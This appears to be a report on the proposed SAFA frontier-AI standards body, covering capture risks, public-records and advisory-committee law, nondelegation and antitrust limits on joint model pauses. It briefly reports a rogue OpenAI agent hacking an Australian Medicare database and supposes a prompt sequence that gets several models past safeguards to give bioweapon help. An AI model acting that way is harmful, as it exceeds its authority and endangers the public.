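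An auditor risks depending on the same companies for both its fees and its licence. Suppose a small non-profit publishes a harsh finding about a founding company's model, and SAFA later tightens its requirements beyond what the non-profit can afford to meet. The change might be reasonable, but without published reasons or an appeal to someone outside the industry, the non-profit could not find out whether it was.

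The leading AI companies have made many voluntary commitments on safety and security, often in general terms. SAFA would define what carrying them out means in practice. This would help companies that already take their commitments seriously, since rivals could no longer claim credit for doing less. But the companies would be interpreting their own commitments, and outsiders who had read them more broadly would have no say.

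SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but the standards could apply to their models later if those models reach the threshold.

Exclusion could help or hurt the companies left out, depending on what the frontier label comes to mean. They save money if the label mainly brings extra work, but they lose business if customers, insurers and governments treat it as a mark of quality, and they had no part in writing the test. Hassabis expected the label to carry "significant prestige", which suggests he saw it partly as a reward. He also promised to exempt startups' and universities' non-frontier models, which would protect them from the costs but not from the loss of standing.

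The threshold also affects safety, because a dangerous model can miss evaluation altogether if SAFA sets it too high, though setting it too low makes developers of harmless models pay for tests that find nothing. Hassabis wanted his framework to cover frontier models from any country, but a private, voluntary American body cannot make foreign developers submit theirs. One such developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July, and it rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

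### Five open questions

Shortly after Hassabis proposed the FINRA model, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that it could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi chief AI adviser at NIST. The three did not want the government to wait, but they identified five questions that it had not resolved. They were writing about a body that would report to the SEC, and each question is harder to resolve without the SEC.

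Companies would pay for the body that evaluates them, which raises questions about its independence. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose debt they rated and whose ratings lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address this problem by having more public governors than industry governors, though critics worry that the public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Supporters reply that only the industry has enough money. Hassabis argued that the body would need large sums to hire top researchers and pay for computing power, and he wanted independent experts on its board. The reports about SAFA do not describe a board.

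A standards body for frontier AI would face national security risks that FINRA has never had. Tests of frontier models will produce findings that could help an attacker, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. If the intelligence agencies become too involved, the body could become an arm of those agencies without the usual protections, but if they stay out, dangerous abilities may go unexamined. Hassabis proposed that the body test models together with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. SAFA could still arrange this by contract, but nobody has reported such an arrangement.

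Nguyen and colleagues doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis hoped that an American start would lead to shared international standards. Stan notes that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI two days before the SAFA report. This call indicates that many governments want a role of their own.

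SAFA might do better than the present system on access and talent. Outside evaluators now see a model when its developer allows it, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. Founders who controlled the models could grant SAFA much wider access by contract, and they employ many of the people who know how to test them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues more broadly that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of frontier AI or judging companies' protections, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). However, a company could later decline to renew the contract that gives SAFA access.

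Measurement is the most technical of the five questions, and researchers have no settled way to assess a frontier model. Benchmarks stop being useful when every model does well on them, and a certificate issued in March may mean little after the developer updates the model in April. Hassabis proposed revising the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually having the body write secret tests of its own. The need for frequent revision is a good argument for a private body, since a federal agency would struggle to revise a binding rule four times a year. But quarterly revision would also give the people with the greatest interest in an easy test four chances a year to influence it.

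### The critics and the supporters' replies

The dispute over SAFA is mostly about whether an industry body would add to public regulation or replace it. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about a system that locks in a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, is less open to self-regulation. She argues that companies are warning about the dangers of their own technology while asking for more freedom to regulate themselves, and she wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

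Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them. Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, but so do the founders, and his point stands regardless. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

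Supporters of the FINRA model have a serious argument that self-regulation can be enforced. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes nearly a century of experience with self-regulatory organisations that write binding rules subject to government approval. On this account, the Frontier Model Forum lacks a statute behind it, compulsory membership and government oversight. These features let a self-regulator discipline a company that would prefer to leave, and let the government correct a self-regulator that favours its members.

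Lawfare defends Hassabis's July proposal but not SAFA, which would reportedly have no government oversight and no statute to compel anyone to join. By Lawfare's test, SAFA would be another voluntary body with more ambitious standards.

Supporters can answer that SAFA is a first step, and the history of the brokerage industry offers some support for this. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of growing federal control, describes how authority moved gradually from private financial regulators to the SEC, which went "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Cato accepts that some of the change was justified, because the private regulators can investigate, fine and exclude firms. On this view, the government tends to take an interest in a private regulator once it has real power, so SAFA might not stay independent.

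But in that example the SEC was ready to step in, and SAFA has no such agency behind it. The nearest equivalent is the Commerce Department, whose action against Fable 5 in June gives companies some reason to fear what happens if their own standards fail. The threat of sudden intervention against one model does little to ensure that SAFA's ordinary decisions are fair.

Whether SAFA becomes a step toward public regulation or a substitute for it will depend partly on what its founders do in Congress once it exists. Lehane said in September that OpenAI would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through", but no bill was likely to pass soon, so his statement is weak evidence of how the company will act. Continued support for a specific law that gave an agency power over SAFA would be much stronger evidence.

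### Does the research on capture apply?

In a 2024 study, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who disagreed about the aims of AI regulation, and asked them how industry influences policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider), 13 named advocacy such as lobbying, and ten named influence over academic research. Nine named companies' control of the information officials receive, seven named deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven named influence through the media. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

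The study describes early 2024, before anyone had proposed a body like SAFA. It records what experts believed was happening and did not test whether influence had changed a particular policy, so it is most useful as a list of places to look for such influence.

Two of the channels, agenda-setting and control over information, fit SAFA closely. The White House asked the companies to agree on standards before it would do more, which let them set the agenda without having to lobby for it. If officials later write a law, they will probably start from SAFA's definitions of a frontier model, an incident and a qualified auditor. The companies would also gain more control over information if SAFA collected incident reports that no agency received.

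The clearest sign of possible capture so far involves companies other than SAFA's founders. The experts' first fear was that industry would prevent regulation altogether, and the draft order for a federal body stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Trump himself opposed AI guardrails and might have dropped the order anyway. If Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition was decisive, it did more to remove public oversight than SAFA's founders did, and SAFA is partly a result of it.

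Capture also requires harm to the public, which nobody can show before SAFA makes its first decisions. Some of those decisions would be evidence for or against capture. A frontier threshold that covered rivals' models but not the founders' unreleased internal ones would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it. An incident rule that let a company avoid telling the victim would also be hard to justify on those grounds. If one of the founders' models failed a test and the result was made public, that would be stronger evidence against capture than any number of independent directors.

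### Public alternatives

Congress already had public proposals before it in September. OpenAI favoured a framework for federal AI governance from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and was open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were developing. Neither was likely to pass before the end of the year, according to Claims Journal. A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would help companies cooperate privately by giving them a narrow antitrust exemption to share information about certain dangers. Its sponsors had folded it into the annual defence bill, which gave it a clearer route into law than the proposals to regulate the companies.

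Two more American proposals, California's plan and the federal FRONTIER Act, followed in November 2026. Both offer a public alternative to leaving the standards to industry. In late September, SAFA's defenders could plausibly present the choice as SAFA or nothing, because the order had stalled and the House of Representatives was not due back until after the elections. Now they also have to explain why a private body would do the work better than a public one, or why the country needs both.

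Australia's federal government has gone further than a proposal from legislators. In November it announced a public AI safety regulator and new requirements, after a rogue OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare database in June, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme, so the hack affected a government service whose users had no connection with the AI industry. A developer operating in Australia may have to answer to that regulator whatever SAFA decides.

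## Which public-records and open-government laws reach an industry body?

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to make an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum release documents. But when the Forum or one of its members sends a document to a federal agency, it usually becomes an agency record. Anyone can then request it, and the agency must release it or show that an exemption applies.

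### What makes a body an agency

FOIA defines an agency to include executive departments, government corporations, government-controlled corporations, independent regulators and other establishments in the executive branch. The definition does not cover a private association, however much influence it has over policy.

Federal money rarely changes that. In the leading case, *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of private physicians and scientists had used federal grants to study five diabetes treatments. Their results suggested that one common drug raised the risk of death from heart disease, and doctors who disputed this asked the government for the raw data. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the grants had not made the group a federal agency, which would have required something close to daily federal supervision.

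Whether these laws reach a body usually depends on who created it. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with a former head of Google as its chairman and executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among its members. The commission argued that FOIA did not apply to it, but a federal judge disagreed, according to EPIC, the privacy group that had sued. If the same executives had met as a trade association, FOIA would not have required them to disclose anything.

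### What makes a document an agency record

Courts read "record" broadly. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* lists a film about tuna fishing as a record. It does not count the rifle from the Kennedy assassination, which contained no information in words or symbols. A written report on an AI model's flaws would easily count as a record.

Whether a document is an *agency* record depends on a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*. According to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, the agency must have created or obtained the document and must control it when the request arrives. Control means that the document came to the agency in the course of its official work. In *Tax Analysts*, a publisher wanted copies of court decisions that the Department had received as a party to tax lawsuits. The Court found that these were agency records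 even though the courts had written them.

In *Forsham*, the government had the right to see the diabetes data, and even to take permanent custody of it, but had never done so. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal funding combined with a right of access did not make the data agency records. On this reasoning, an agreement that lets officials inspect a developer's internal incident log would not give the public access to the log. The log would become an agency record only if the officials took a copy, and a developer can prevent that by showing them the log only on its own screens.

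This way around the law has limits. FOIA also covers records that a contractor stores for an agency. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), a federal appeals court treated data held by a contractor as agency records because the agency had commissioned the work and tightly controlled what the contractor could do with the data. In 1998, Congress also limited the effect of *Forsham* by letting requesters obtain the data behind published, federally funded research that an agency relies on for an action with the force of law. That change does not cover research that companies fund themselves. FOIA also does not require an agency to create records, so if nobody takes notes on a conversation, there is nothing to request.

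### How the law protects what companies send in

Exemption 4 of FOIA lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone outside government and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, disputes over the exemption were about what "confidential" meant. From 1974, most courts asked whether disclosing information would probably cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied it, or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

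The closest precedent for AI safety reports comes from the nuclear industry. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected reports of problems at its members' plants. The Institute gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the Commission not release them without the Institute's consent. A campaign group linked to the consumer organisation Public Citizen asked for the reports.

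In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the regulator by seven votes to four. It held that information a company supplies voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The requester cannot win its release by arguing that disclosure would do no harm.

The regulator could have demanded these reports but chose not to. The campaigners warned that agencies and companies could therefore agree to keep safety information secret by calling its submission voluntary. The majority answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. The ruling makes sense if the regulator would otherwise have seen less, though that does not settle whether the arrangement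 made nuclear plants safer. But it means that a safety body can share a document with the government and still, in effect, decide whether the public sees it.

The Supreme Court went further in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in from food stamps. The newspaper won in the lower courts and the department decided not to appeal, but a grocers' trade association stepped in and took the case to the Supreme Court. Stewart and Sanders (2019), in *Secrecy, Inc*, describe the ruling as overturning 45 years of precedent that required proof of substantial competitive harm. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary.

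*Argus Leader* matters for AI because it narrows the difference between voluntary and compulsory reports. Under the older rule, the public could more easily obtain information that a company had to file than information it had volunteered. Now, even if a law required developers to report serious flaws to the government, the public might not be able to see the reports.

Requesters' one remaining argument is that disclosure would cause no foreseeable harm. Since 2016 an agency has had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York read this as requiring foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A developer could probably show such harm for an unpatched flaw, but would find it harder two years after fixing it. Exemption 4 has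 no exception for cases where the public interest outweighs the company's. The Trade Secrets Act also generally makes it a crime for officials to release information that falls within the exemption, so an agency that favors disclosure cannot simply choose to release it.

### Cooperative research agreements

Each member of the NIST AI consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory work with outside parties on a shared research project. Both the government and the outside parties can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the outside parties can contribute money.

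The statute behind these agreements adds two protections against disclosure to those in FOIA. It forbids the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that a partner supplies during the research. It also lets the laboratory withhold, for up to five years, information that the joint research produces, if that information would have counted as confidential had a partner supplied it.

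The five-year rule closes a gap in Exemption 4, which covers only information that an agency obtained from someone else. Suppose CAISI, the government's AI testing centre within NIST, tests a developer's model and finds that it gives dangerous help with a pathogen. Because the government produced the finding, Exemption 4 would be hard to apply, except where the finding reveals something the company supplied. If the testing took place under a cooperative research agreement, CAISI could still withhold the finding for five years, by which time the model would probably be long out of use.

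CAISI tests frontier models under agreements with individual companies, which can take different legal forms. The first, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release evaluations and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones, according to OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The five-year protection covers only cooperative research agreements, so for any other kind CAISI would have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions to withhold records.

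Emails that consortium members send to NIST staff are agency records, and so are NIST's notes of meetings. Documents that members exchange without copying in a NIST employee are probably not. NIST published the first list of more than 200 members in February 2024, but outsiders have no right to attend working groups or comment on drafts before NIST decides to publish them.

### The law on shared cyber threats

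Some reports about AI models have stronger protection from disclosure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a way for private companies to voluntarily share information about threats with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the Act's protections, which include an exemption from FOIA, limits on liability and a guarantee that sharing does not waive legal privilege. The Act also overrides state records laws.

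The Act protects "cyber threat indicators", a term that includes security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. A jailbreak that makes a model write attack code may fit this definition, but one that makes a model explain how to grow a virus fits much less well, because the Act defines security controls by their role in protecting computer systems and the information on them. A company might still label both as cyber threats, and a requester who cannot see the documents would struggle to prove the label wrong.

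The Act is close to expiring. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it in short steps. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that a stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035. If the Act lapses again, its protections will still cover information that companies shared while it was in force, but new submissions would have to rely on Exemption 4.

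### A test of these rules in 2026

One current lawsuit shows how the exemptions work together. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, opened in July with a two-page press release. In early August the White House said the framework was finished but would not reveal its contents, participants or legal basis, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement for the non-profit Protect Democracy.

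Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the text of the framework, the companies taking part in each scheme, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE and the legal authority for both. When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, two of the agencies had not acknowledged the request, and a third had objected that it came as an attachment.

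The answer came on 30 October. The Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four, had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Three kinds of document made up the total:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; the 2015 cyber-sharing Act; internal deliberation and legal advice |
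| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Emails and a letter telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release | 46 | National security; the 2015 Act; confidential business information |

The government withheld the trusted partners' names partly because, it said, it had derived them from companies' confidential customer lists. The names were in messages the government itself wrote to tell companies which customers it had cleared for early access. If a court accepts the argument, a government decision about who may use a product could become confidential because a company supplied the names.

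The national security claim is also open to challenge. FOIA's Exemption 1 covers only classified material, and El-Mallawany stated that the White House had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. The claim and the acknowledgment could both be true, since executive-branch rules have long allowed officials to classify a document after someone requests it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

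The request still gave Protect Democracy some information, because an agency defending a refusal in court normally has to list each document and explain why it is withholding it, in what lawyers call a Vaughn index. The index showed that the framework runs to seven pages and that the government cites a draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for both schemes. It included nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. Nobody could force the Frontier Model Forum to produce such a list.

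### When government borrows a private panel

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that advise the executive branch. A committee under the Act must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and make its papers available, subject to FOIA's exemptions. The National AI Advisory Committee, whose first members in 2022 included executives from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, worked under these rules.

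The Act applies to committees that an agency establishes or "utilizes", so whether it could cover an industry body depends on what "utilizes" means. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body. The Justice Department had for decades asked the committee to rate possible federal judges, and relied on the ratings. The Court accepted that the Department did "utilize" the committee in the ordinary sense of the word, but held that Congress had not meant to cover a private group that the government merely consults.

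The appeals court in Washington has since held that the Act covers a panel only if the agency actually manages or controls it. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the Food and Drug Administration had hired a private scientific federation, which set up its own expert panel to advise on food ingredients. The Act did not cover the panel because the federation controlled it.

These cases make it unlikely that the Act would reach SAFA, the planned self-regulator. The White House asked its founders to agree on standards, and officials may later adopt those standards, but neither step amounts to managing SAFA. The facts resemble those in *Public Citizen*, where the government had also asked for the advice it used.

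The NIST consortium is a harder case, because the agency convened it and runs it. The argument that the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply is that members do research together, while the Act covers groups formed to obtain advice. That argument works while members are developing ways to measure a model's skills. It would be weaker if a working group jointly recommended a test for CAISI to adopt, because the group would then look much more like an advisory committee.

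Congress can write openness rules for a private body when courts have struggled to decide whether existing law covers it. In 1997 the same appeals court held that the Act covered committees of the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises government. Within the year Congress exempted the Academy from most of the Act, but barred agencies from using its committees' advice unless the Academy names committee members and takes public comments on them, opens the meetings at which it gathers evidence, and publishes summaries of its closed meetings. The committees can still deliberate in private. No equivalent rules exist for an AI industry body.

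### State laws that follow the work

Some states look past a body's legal form to the work it does. In Connecticut, a private body can be the "functional equivalent" of a public agency. The state's highest court laid down four factors in 1980, which appear in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nongovernmental bodies*, a guide to state records laws:

1. whether the body performs a governmental function;
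2. how much government funding it receives;
3. how far government is involved in it or regulates it;
4. whether government created it.

The body in that case met all four. A later decision held that a body need not meet every one. A volunteer fire department counted as a public agency, while the Connecticut Humane Society and a New Haven community television station did not.

SAFA would do badly on this test. The government didn't create it, and the reports describe no public funding or official oversight. A Connecticut court might treat writing safety rules for an industry as a governmental function, but private standards organisations have done similar work for more than a century. If a state hired SAFA to certify AI systems, or required companies to pass its tests, the case for covering it would be much stronger.

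Other states use different tests. Florida courts weigh six factors, including whether the private body plays an integral part in an agency's decisions. Arkansas looks for direct public funding and for work intertwined with the government's, and Georgia's law covers records of private bodies that perform a service for an agency. The law in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, is much narrower. It reaches a private body mainly if an elected body created it to exercise delegated authority, or if a local agency funds it and has appointed one of the agency's own members to its board.

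Courts can also narrow these laws. Stewart and Sanders describe a 2015 ruling on the Greater Houston Partnership, a body similar to a chamber of commerce that a city paid to do public work. The Texas Supreme Court held that the payments did not make the partnership subject to the state's records law, because they did not amount to the "support" the law required.

Records can be easier to get from a body's members than from the body itself. The NIST consortium includes state and local governments, and public universities take part in several AI bodies. State law generally lets people request a state employee's emails about that work, even when it does not cover the body. Some states accept requests only from their own residents.

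### One flaw, five places

Suppose a developer discovers that a short sequence of prompts gets past the safeguards of its own model and two rivals' models, and that all three then give detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer writes a ten-page report, and a journalist asks for a copy. Her chances of getting one depend on where the developer sent the report.

| Where the report is | Can she get it? | Deciding rule |
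|---|---|---|
| (a) Only with other companies | No | No agency created or obtained it (*Forsham*, *Tax Analysts*) |
| (b) With CAISI, given voluntarily | Probably not | Exemption 4, under *Critical Mass* |
| (c) With CAISI, under a cooperative research agreement | Probably not, and CAISI can withhold its own findings for five years | The research-agreement statute |
| (d) Filed under a legal duty | Depends on that law, and otherwise probably not | The reporting law, or Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader* |
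| (e) With a state agency | Sometimes | The state's records law and its exemptions |

In case (a), the journalist would need a leak, or a lawsuit in which a court ordered the companies to produce the report, even though it affects public safety and several companies acted on it. If the companies shared it through the Forum's information-sharing agreement, the Forum would be no more obliged to release it than they are.

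In case (b), she can at least test the claim. CAISI would have to search for the report and release any part it could reasonably separate from the confidential material. If the developer had already described the flaw at a conference or to its customers, it could hardly claim to have kept the information private. The date the government learned of the flaw might be the most useful fact she could get, and it is hard to see how that would count as the company's commercial information.

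Case (c) differs most in public access to the government's own work. If CAISI reproduced the flaw and judged it more serious than the developer had, the journalist would have a reasonable argument for obtaining that judgement in case (b). In case (c), CAISI could withhold it for five years under the research agreement.

In case (d), the journalist would be relying on a duty that federal law doesn't generally impose. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, does require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days in most cases. The same law exempts those reports from the state's public-records act and has the office publish anonymised summaries each year. The legislature apparently decided that companies would report more candidly if the public could not read the originals. A legislature that wanted the reports to be public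 could say so in the statute, and a company could then hardly claim that the government had promised it secrecy.

The European Union has a broader duty. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. EU access law covers documents that the Commission receives as well as those it writes. The Commission can withhold a document to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The journalist could therefore argue that the danger to the public outweighs the company's interest, an argument that Exemption 4 doesn't allow in the United States. The AI Act's confidentiality rules would count against her.

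Case (e) might arise if a state hospital system bought one of the models and the developer warned it about the flaw. The outcome would then depend on the state's trade-secret exemption, and these exemptions vary by state. Before Texas changed its law in 2019, a court ruling in favour of Boeing had led the attorney general to deny nearly 4,000 requests for government contracts with private companies, according to Stewart and Sanders. One city used the ruling to withhold the fee it had paid a pop singer to perform at its holiday parade.

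### How far "beyond the law" is right

The claim holds completely for documents that never leave the companies, including the Forum's internal arguments over thresholds, its members' exchanges about flaws, and records of almost everything SAFA would do if it launches without a government partner. The rules also give companies a reason not to hand documents over, because a developer that shows officials a document without leaving a copy avoids the question of exemptions altogether.

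Public-records law applies to any record that reaches CAISI or a state agency. A requester can get a list of what exists and a stated reason for each refusal, and can have a judge review that reason. The obstacle to disclosure is a set of exemptions that Congress wrote or the courts widened, and Congress could narrow them without changing the legal status of any industry body.

Delay makes even FOIA requests that should succeed less useful. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. Frontier developers often replace a model in less time.

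Moving a decision from an industry body into government does not necessarily make it visible. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that technology companies as well as policy groups have complained about the government's secrecy over model assessments. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is subject to FOIA, withheld all seven pages of the government's framework, while the Forum has published an outline of its information-sharing agreement, though no law required it to.

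## What other law limits private bodies that set rules for an industry?

The public can't file a records request with the Frontier Model Forum, but other laws still apply to its members. The U.S. Constitution limits how much power the government can give to private parties, antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and people injured by an unsafe product can sue. These checks mostly help those with a direct stake, such as a rival, a customer or an expelled member. Outsiders usually see an industry body's internal documents only when one of these parties goes to court.

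### When the government lends its power

The private nondelegation doctrine, the rule against handing government power to private parties, grew out of *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry, including small mines that had not agreed to them. The Court ruled this way partly because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would be regulating.

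Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal companies would propose minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the agency and the agency set the prices.

The main modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private non-profit estimates what the programmes will cost, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the percentage of revenue that each company pays, which was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. A campaign group argued that the FCC had in effect let a private company set a tax.

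The Court disagreed. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before they take effect. Anyone who objects to a decision by the non-profit can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh. The challengers called the FCC's approval a rubber stamp, but the Court said it did not matter how often the agency changed the figures, as long as they could not take effect without its consent.

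The rule therefore guarantees that a public official is responsible for the decision, but not that the official has examined it closely. That responsibility still matters in practice, because an agency generally has to follow administrative law when it adopts a private body's rule. The SEC, for instance, publishes FINRA's proposed rules for public comment.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested whether the doctrine also limits punishment. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an order to stop certain practices, and had begun a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. Expulsion could have put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but let the rest of the proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary, and the court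 held only that Alpine would probably win on this point. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

None of these limits apply to a purely voluntary body. The Supreme Court described a violation as a law that allows non-governmental entities to govern, so without such a law there is nothing to challenge. If SAFA, the planned self-regulator, launches without a statute, companies will follow its thresholds by choice or under contract. Customers and insurers might effectively force them to comply, but commercial pressure doesn't count as government power. The White House's request that the founders agree on standards probably doesn't count either, since it binds nobody else.

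The doctrine would apply if the government made SAFA's tests compulsory, as Hassabis originally proposed. An agency would then have to adopt the tests and, after *Alpine*, might have to review a failing grade before the grade could keep a model off the market. The FCC's subsidy programme shows that an agency can approve private figures every quarter, which is how often Hassabis suggested revising the tests.

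The FCC's non-profit estimated costs under detailed rules and had no authority to make policy, whereas deciding how much biological skill makes a model too dangerous is a policy judgement. But the coal boards in *Sunshine Anthracite* also made judgements when they proposed prices, so an agency could probably accept a private body's proposed threshold if it kept the power to change it.

The doctrine may not last in its present form. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority in the FCC case but wrote separately to question whether the doctrine is viable, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

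### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law does apply to voluntary bodies, and it is the legal check most likely to block their actions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons.

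Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing improvement. The companies can then show that it helps competition, perhaps by producing something that none of them could have made alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

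Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most safety cooperation would fall under the rule of reason and probably survive it. His examples include companies that test each other's models or share accident reports. An agreement to delay a model is legally riskier because it restricts output by keeping a product off the market.

Felstead illustrates this with a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

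| Arrangement | What the companies promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To stop certain work when a signatory's model fails | High, because a court may treat the contract as illegal in itself |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and agrees to stop if the auditor reports another company's failure | Uncertain, because one company's failure still halts the others, though an independent auditor using objective tests would help their defence |
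| Legal requirement | Nothing; a law orders the pause | None for obeying the law |

SAFA could come to resemble the shared auditor. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies need a third party to pass safety information between them, because exchanging it directly could breach antitrust law. An intermediary can remove prices and release dates from what it passes on. But Felstead's analysis suggests that an intermediary can't protect a joint halt from legal challenge when each company's promise to stop depends on what happens to the others.

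*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes it difficult for the companies to use their natural defence, that a pause prevents disasters. The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason is about effects on competition and does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. A developer who defended a joint pause by saying that racing causes accidents would be making nearly the same argument.

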